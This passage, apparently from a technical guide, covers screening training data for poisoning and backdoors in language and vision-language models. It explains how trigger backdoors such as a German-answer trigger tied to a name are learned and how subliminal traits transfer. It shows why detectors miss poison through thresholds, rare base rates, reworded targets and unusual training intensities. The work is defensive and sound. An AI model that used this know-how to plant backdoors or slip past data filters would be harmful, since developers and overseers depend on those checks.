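A regression with two weights can show why clean data might have this effect. Suppose each row of a dataset records whether the training task is present (u), whether the trigger is present (v), and how much of the unwanted trait the response carries (y). Ridge regression finds the weights that fit the rows best while paying a penalty for large weights. With penalties of 1 on the task weight and 9 on the trigger weight, it minimises

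Σᵢ (yᵢ − b_task uᵢ − b_trig vᵢ)² + b_task² + 9 b_trig²

In an example with 100 poisoned rows, each row has u = 1, v = 1 and y = 1. Task and trigger always occur together, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, and the penalties determine the split. The penalty coefficient on the task weight is one-ninth of the one on the trigger weight, so the task weight ends up nine times larger, at 0.89 compared with about 0.10. In an ordinary conversation that mentions the trigger but doesn't involve the task, the model would show only a tenth of the trait.

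If we now add 1,000 clean rows with u = 1, v = 0 and y = 0, the task weight falls from 0.89 to 0.01, because the higher weight would produce large errors on all of them. Only the trigger can then fit the poisoned rows, so its weight rises to about 0.91.

This is an illustration with invented numbers, but it has the same form as Clarke and colleagues' own model. They write a for the penalty on the task and c for the penalty on the trigger, and assume that c is much larger because a name is a small part of a prompt. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger is

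L = 1 / [1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)]

The extra term q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poison, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task without the trigger. Setting a = 1, c = 9 and q = 1 gives the weights above. For their figures, they chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as illustrative values. With these, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 0.03 alone and L = 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. L is a share of the trait, not the rate of German answers, so 0.76 is not directly comparable to the measured 72.0%, though the two are close.

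The formula does predict the general pattern. L stays at 0.03 when the clean data is unrelated. When the total number of examples is fixed, L peaks at an intermediate share of poison. Poisoning fails if there are too few poisoned examples, no matter how much clean data there is. In the experiments, poisoning Qwen3-8B took about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones.

Measurements of the trained models' hidden states are also consistent with this explanation. Clarke and colleagues found the direction in which a German instruction moves these states. In a model trained on poison alone, the states had shifted slightly in that direction for every name, though the shift wasn't visible in the model's answers. In a model trained on the mixture, they had shifted about six times as far for Michael as in the first model, and hardly at all for other names.

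The regression leaves some results unexplained. It predicts that poison alone never works, yet Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data, and learned it perfectly from 200,000. Batch size also mattered. With 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, training in batches of 64 or fewer never produced the backdoor, apparently because most batches contained no poisoned list.

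### Traits in unrelated data

The German lists are an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs have no visible connection to the trait. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the original research, says that this happens only when both models share a base model. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) report in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that later experiments have found weak transfer between different base models.

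*Phantom Transfer* reports a related kind of poison that survived 11 data-level defences, none of which used the losses or gradients of the model being trained. Feng and colleagues describe follow-up work that found faint traces of the trait in those data. People and language models can often recognise these traces, so the poison may not be entirely invisible.

Feng and colleagues also show that the same data can look harmless or harmful depending on the training method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 25,800 number lists generated by a copy of the model that was instructed to love cats. The trained model named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, but 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transmitted the preference strongly. Liang and colleagues found that adapters resist some backdoors better than full fine-tuning does,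 so testing data with either method does not reliably show its effect under the other.

### Whether gradients would reveal the poison

These experiments show that poison can pass a content filter, and that a model trained on the poison alone can pass a behavioural test. They don't show whether someone who tracked gradients while training on the full mixture would detect the poison. Clarke and colleagues did not test such a detector, and there appears to be no published test of one on this kind of mixture.

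The small regression gives one reason for optimism. When the training data is only the 100 poisoned rows, adding one clean row raises the trigger weight from 0.10 to 0.18, while adding another poisoned row barely changes it. In the full mixture, however, one more poisoned row raises the trigger weight about 100 times as much as one more clean row, so an influence estimate computed on the full mixture might rank the poisoned rows first. But the regression's data includes a column for how much of the trait each row carries. A screener looking at a list of integers has no such column, and the trait may account for only a tiny part of the list's gradient.

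The closest experiment is by Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. They biased models towards a particular animal, using either a system prompt or a steering vector (a fixed list of values added to the model's hidden states), and had them generate lists of numbers. They ran the lists through the original, untrained model and averaged the gradients with respect to its hidden states.

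For lists from steered models, the average gradient pointed partly along the steering vector for the right animal. In Gemma 2B, adding this gradient to the hidden states made the model moderately more likely to prefer that animal. The signal was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B. For lists from prompted models, the gradients revealed nothing about the animal in either model, and Clarke and colleagues' German lists came from a prompted model.

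Hadley and Gultepe also acknowledge that they could recognise the signal only because they already had the correct steering vectors. They averaged over datasets written entirely by one biased model, and took the gradients before any training. The result is discouraging for filters that run before training, such as GradSentry, but it doesn't show what individual gradients would look like once a model has started to connect Michael with German.

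Two other methods look for an unknown trait in whole datasets. The first is STIFLE, from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026). It trains the same base model separately on several datasets generated by one suspect model, then looks for a direction that all the weight changes share to nearly the same degree. Suppose three weight changes have components of 2, 6 and 10 along a direction for some useful skill, and 1.05, 0.9 and 1.05 along a direction for the trait. The averages are 6 and 1, so the average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by the variance of its three components gives 0.56 for the skill and 200 for the trait, so the trait dominates. The screener can then exaggerate that direction in the model and check which topics appear in its output.

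*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) presents the second method, SALVE, which searches for a readable prompt that would explain the dataset. In the standard setting, it reliably finds one that names the trait, and it sometimes succeeds even when a model trained on the data doesn't acquire the trait. Both methods could warn a screener about a dataset, but neither identifies the bad rows. STIFLE also assumes that the suspect model wrote all of the data, rather than a small part of a mixture.

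A direct test would be to train on Clarke and colleagues' mixture, save checkpoints throughout, and compute every example's gradient at each one. The mixture would also need a decoy, such as 5,000 lists for a user called Peter written without the German instruction. Without it, a detector could separate Michael's lists from the others by their shared name alone, which a word count could also do. If the detector ranked Michael's lists no higher than Peter's, it would have found a natural feature of the data rather than the poison.

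## Setting the threshold and checking what was flagged

A filter scores every example, and the screener must decide which scores are high enough to act on. The best threshold depends heavily on how rare the poisoned examples are, which the screener usually doesn't know.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a dataset has 50,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter catches all 250 but also flags 2.83% of the clean examples, which was GradSentry's average false positive rate on four clean datasets. The filter will flag 0.0283 × 49,750 ≈ 1,408 clean examples along with the 250 poisoned ones, so its precision is 250/1,658, or about 15%.

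The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of poison.

| Poisoned examples in 50,000 | Clean examples flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,415 | 1,415 | 0% |
| 50 | 1,414 | 1,464 | 3% |
| 250 | 1,408 | 1,658 | 15% |
| 5,000 | 1,274 | 6,274 | 80% |

The last row has 10% poison, the share in many published tests. In the first row, every flag is a false alarm, yet the number of flags is only 15% lower than with 250 poisoned examples. A screener can't tell from that difference whether a dataset contains poison, because false positive rates vary between datasets by much more than that, as GradSentry's did.

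In general, if r is the recall, f the false positive rate and π the share of examples that are poisoned,

precision = rπ / [rπ + f(1 − π)]

With full recall and 250 poisoned examples, f would have to fall to 0.5% before half the flags were correct.

Improta measured this effect with the code scanner Semgrep on 1,200 samples. With no poison, Semgrep flagged 91 clean samples. With 60 poisoned samples, it caught 35 and flagged 80 clean ones, a precision of 30%. With 240 poisoned samples, it caught 149 and flagged 38 clean ones, a precision of 80%. Recall rose only from 58% to 62%. Part of the gain in precision came from a lower false positive rate, but precision would have risen to about 69% even at the earlier rate.

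### Three ways to set a threshold

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold, but scores shift from one model to another. Zhao and colleagues ran GradSentry on the same dataset with several models and found that the best threshold was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. A threshold chosen on Vicuna could miss poisoned examples on Qwen, and one chosen on Qwen could flag many clean examples on Vicuna. The direction of the scores can also reverse. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) reports a detector that usually scored poisoned examples higher than clean ones, but at 10% poison its AUC was 0.0, meaning that every poisoned example scored below every clean one.

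Another rule removes a fixed percentage of the data. This makes the workload predictable but limits precision. Removing the top 1% of 50,000 examples takes out 500, so with 250 poisoned examples precision can't exceed 50%. Removing the top 5% lowers that limit to 10%. The rule also removes the same percentage from a clean dataset, and it always misses some poisoned examples if their share of the data is larger than the percentage removed.

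The third approach looks for a natural break in the scores. GradSentry, for example, uses the low point between two peaks. But if 250 of 50,000 examples are poisoned, the second peak contains only one example in 200, and the tail of the clean scores can easily hide it.

In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared a fixed percentage cutoff with one that adapts to the data. TraceGuard filters image-text datasets, including data for fine-tuning vision-language models. It looks for repeated phrases and for examples whose text and image resemble different parts of the dataset, and doesn't use training dynamics. Across 19 attacks, it caught 98.4% of the poisoned examples on average and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean ones.

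When 20% of the data carried a backdoor called BadCLIP++, removing a fixed 5% left the attack success rate at 97.6%, while the adaptive threshold lowered it to 4.0%. But at all four poisoning rates tested below 5%, TraceGuard removed 10% of the data each time but none of the BadCLIP++ examples. Adapting the threshold can't help if the scores don't separate poisoned examples from clean ones, and knowing the true amount of poison doesn't solve that problem either. In another test, where half the data was poisoned, removing the top half of a simpler ranking caught only 50.8% of the poison.

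If a person will read the flagged examples, the screener can rank them and read from the top until bad ones become rare, without choosing a threshold in advance. A program that deletes examples automatically needs a much stricter threshold, and the checks below should come before it deletes anything.

### Planting known test examples

The first check is to add examples whose status the screener knows and see where they rank. These examples should go into a copy of the dataset so that they can't affect the model the company will use. Any behaviour they teach should be harmless, such as ending a reply with the name of a colour.

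Several kinds are worth planting:

- ordinary examples with wrong labels
- a rare trigger with a fixed response
- a trigger made of common words, with responses that vary
- a long, correct response with one short addition
- correctly labelled examples chosen to teach an unwanted association
- rare but valid examples, such as Welsh questions with good answers, which the filter should leave alone

The results give a separate recall for each kind of poison and a false positive rate for the rare valid examples. If the filter catches all 20 planted examples of one kind, the screener can be 95% confident that its recall for similar examples is at least 86%. If it catches all 60 of 60, that minimum rises to 95%. These estimates assume that the filter catches or misses each example independently, which isn't true for a clustering filter. It may catch 60 examples that share a trigger but miss them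 when there are only five, so the screener should also vary the number planted.

Each kind of planted example should have its own copy of the dataset, because one attack can keep a filter from detecting another. When Li, Xiao and colleagues mixed two attacks, TraceGuard caught every BadCLIP++ example but only 4.67% of the examples with a simple patch trigger. When they added two more attacks, it caught at least 90% of the patch examples and almost none of the BadCLIP++ ones. Planted examples could therefore cause a filter to miss real poison, so the screener should also run it on the original data.

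### Matching for length, topic and source

A filter may catch the planted examples because of an incidental feature, such as their length. To check for this, the screener can test whether the filter still separates planted examples from clean ones matched on length, topic and source. This extends the length-matched test suggested for GradSentry.

The share of clean examples a filter removes can depend heavily on their source and the data they are mixed with. TraceGuard removed 5% of CC3M, a clean collection of web images and captions, when it was filtered on its own. When Li, Xiao and colleagues mixed CC3M with equal numbers of clean examples from three other sources, the filter removed 41% of the CC3M examples, compared with 6% of those from one of the other sources.

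A screener should count flags by source and by example length. If one source supplies 10% of the examples and 60% of the flags, the source may be unusual, or an attacker may have contributed to it. Ranking examples within each source helps find the odd ones, unless most of the source is poisoned.

### Reading flagged and unflagged examples

In the dataset with 1,658 flags, a random sample of 100 flagged examples would contain about 15 poisoned ones. That is usually enough for the screener to notice a repeated phrase or behaviour, and then search the whole dataset for it.

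The sample should also include unflagged examples, mixed in so that the reader can't tell which are which. Comparing the two groups shows whether the flagged examples are worse, but it is a poor test of whether any poison remains. If the filter had missed 25 of the 250 poisoned examples, a random sample of 300 unflagged examples would have only a 14% chance of including any of them. The reader is likely to find more by checking the examples just below the threshold.

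People who read the flagged examples make mistakes too. *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) examined whether a filter for construction-robotics data was rejecting rare human poses. A test with added noise showed that the pose labels weren't reliable enough for a simple audit, but other measurements confirmed that the filter selectively rejected some poses. For text, having two people label the same sample independently gives a rough idea of how far to trust the labels.

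The labelled sample can then help check the remaining data. *SAGE* (2026) compares that data with verified examples of both clean and poisoned data, whereas most defences of this kind use only clean ones. The examples need to be verified because a supposedly clean reference set may contain poison. *SAGE* reports that, in earlier tests, five defences failed badly when less than 1% of their reference set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one detector perform worse than chance.

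### Removing the flagged examples and retraining

The next check is to train one model on the full dataset, one without the flagged examples, and one without an equal number of randomly chosen examples. Without the third model, the screener can't tell whether any improvement came from removing the right examples or just from training on less data.

Li, Xiao and colleagues ran this comparison on three attacks, with three random seeds each. The table gives the average attack success rate and its standard deviation.

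| Examples removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% ± 12.5 | 67.2% ± 3.5 | 88.7% ± 3.2 |
| Random set of equal size | 28.4% ± 22.4 | 57.5% ± 2.6 | 88.8% ± 1.8 |
| Flagged by TraceGuard | 1.6% ± 0.3 | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 4.2% ± 1.9 |
| All poisoned examples | 1.3% ± 0.1 | 0.1% ± 0.0 | 5.6% ± 1.1 |

Random removal lowered BadCLIP's success rate by almost ten points. Without this control, a weak filter that achieved the same drop would have looked useful. TraceGuard did far better than random removal on all three attacks and about as well as removing every poisoned example.

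The spread in the first column shows why one run of each kind isn't enough. Pallakonda and colleagues trained four models with close to the number of poisoned examples needed to implant a backdoor, varying only the random seed. The models' final losses were within 0.007 of one another, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

A screener who doesn't know the trigger can't measure a real backdoor this way. They can still check whether filtering removes the planted backdoor, and compare the outputs of the filtered and unfiltered models on ordinary tasks.

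Measurements of ordinary performance need the same controls. After an attack called Shadowcast, removing only the poisoned examples that TraceGuard had caught lowered accuracy on clean inputs from 90% to 70%. A fall in accuracy therefore doesn't always mean that the filter removed good data. Evaluators should also test all the models on the same unfiltered data. *Beyond the Model* (2026) found that filtering clinical data can change how difficult a prediction task is, so scores on differently filtered datasets may not be comparable.

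### Why high recall can leave a working backdoor

Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so the number left after filtering matters most, and recall alone doesn't give that number. If 50 examples are enough for an attack, a filter must catch more than 80% of the poisoned examples when the attacker plants 250, more than 95% when they plant 1,000, and more than 99% when they plant 5,000.

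Catching a few more poisoned examples can matter more than all the earlier removals when the number left is close to the point where the attack success rate jumps. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) found that a few dozen poisoned recordings were enough to cause such a jump in speech recognition, and removing 99% of the poison still left 54. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) found a similar jump on two image datasets when about 0.2% of the data was poisoned.

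TraceGuard had this problem with the ToxicTextCLIP attack. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack success rate rose slightly, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate set of single training runs, the success rate was 81% with no filtering and 79% after removing only the poisoned examples TraceGuard had caught. Removing the missed ones as well lowered it to 1.6%.

The missed examples are also the ones whose scores are hardest to distinguish from those of clean data, so lowering the threshold may add many false alarms before it catches them. Reviewers could make better use of the same reading time by checking examples flagged by a second filter that uses a different kind of signal.

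### Deciding what to do with a flag

Removing an example is the safest choice once a reader has confirmed that it is poisoned. Relabelling suits ordinary mistakes if someone knows the right answer. It could also help against a known backdoor, because pairing prompts that contain the trigger with normal responses trains the model to respond normally when the trigger appears. Relabelling is riskier when the reader isn't sure which part of the example is malicious.

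Down-weighting keeps an example but reduces its effect on training. It makes sense for ambiguous examples but is a poor way to handle suspected poison. At a given training step, 1,000 poisoned examples with a weight of 0.1 have about the same combined effect as 100 at full weight, and 100 are enough for some attacks.

Rare valid examples should stay in the dataset, with a note saying who checked them so that the next screener doesn't have to repeat the work. If there is no time to read every flagged example, the screener can leave the unread ones out of training but store them, so that someone can restore the good ones later. Li, Xiao and colleagues caution that removing an example doesn't prove that its contributor acted in bad faith.

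### What filtering out too much costs

A filter can remove a large share of a small group's examples while barely changing the average false positive rate. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 examples are Welsh questions and the filter removes 20 of them. The Welsh portion loses 40% of its data, but the overall false positive rate rises by only 0.04 percentage points.

There is evidence that filters affect minority groups more. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a filter that removes examples to protect privacy, using handwritten digits coloured so that one colour was rarer in each class. The filter removed minority examples more often, and the model's performance fell more on that group.

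The study measured how easily an outsider could tell that a particular example had been in the training data. The score was 1.145 for a minority example and 0.043 for a majority one, which means the model had memorised the minority example much more. A model is more likely to memorise a rare example because it has few similar ones to learn from, so a filter that targets memorised examples will tend to remove minority examples even when their labels are correct.

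Content-based filters can have a similar effect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters described in them for removing harmful text from pretraining data. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also reduced the representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination. In medicine, *Beyond the Model* warns against dropping patients with incomplete records, because the gaps often reflect how ill a patient was or what a doctor decided.

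Removing low-scoring data doesn't always improve the model. *FineVision* (2025) scored a large image-and-text dataset for quality and found that models trained on the data left after filtering at various thresholds were generally no better than one trained on all of it. It also cites work in which keeping only English examples raised scores on Western-centred benchmarks but harmed performance for poorer groups. A filter can therefore raise benchmark scores while harming a group the benchmark leaves out.

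Before deleting anything, a screener should calculate the share removed from each language, topic and source. After retraining, they should test the model on each group separately.

### Detectors tested under one kind of training

Published detection rates also depend on how the researchers trained the poisoned models. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors that classify a whole model as backdoored or clean. Two, PICCOLO and DBS, search for a string that makes the model misclassify clean inputs. The third, a meta classifier, learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights.

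They planted backdoors in text classifiers using three levels of training:

| Training | Poisoned share | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | at 70% attack success |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | at 70% attack success |
| Aggressive | 3% | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | after 200 epochs |

Moderate training is close to the settings in standard benchmarks. With RoBERTa-base, conservative and aggressive training both made backdoors harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of 18 comparisons. On Llama 3.2 1B, the meta classifier detected 77% of backdoored models after moderate training, 17% after conservative training and 7% after aggressive training. The backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time at all three levels.

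Conservative and aggressive training defeat detectors in different ways. In one conservatively trained model, the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so even a search that found the trigger might not have recognised it. Aggressive training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger and nothing close to it, which leaves the search with no gradient to follow. It also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble those the meta classifier was trained on. Yan and colleagues suggest calibrating detectors on models trained at a wider range of intensities.

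These experiments assume an attacker who controls the training, and they didn't test filters that score individual examples. Someone screening a dataset usually chooses the learning rate and number of epochs themselves, but the result still matters to them because loss and gradient scores also depend on those settings, as Wan and colleagues found with their loss filter. A screener should therefore test planted examples under the settings of the final run.

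### Signs that a published score will not carry over

Several features of a published test should make a screener doubt that its score will hold for their own data:

- Poison made up 5% or 10% of the data, which makes precision and F1 look much better than they would be with rare poison.
- The researchers didn't run the filter on clean data, or they used the poison labels to choose the threshold.
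- Every attack used the same malicious response, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests.
- The results come from one model or one set of training conditions. TraceGuard's recall on BadCLIP++ was 100% with one image-and-text encoder and 1% with another.
- The method needs a perfectly clean reference set, and nobody tested it with a few poisoned examples in that set.
- The false positive rate is an average, with no figures for separate sources or groups.
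- There was only one training run, or no comparison with removing a random set.
- The attacker who supposedly knew about the defence never changed what it measures. When Li, Xiao and colleagues gave an attacker just two alternative wordings for the target text, TraceGuard's recall on Text-Guided Backdoor fell from 100% to 13%, and the unfiltered attack still worked.
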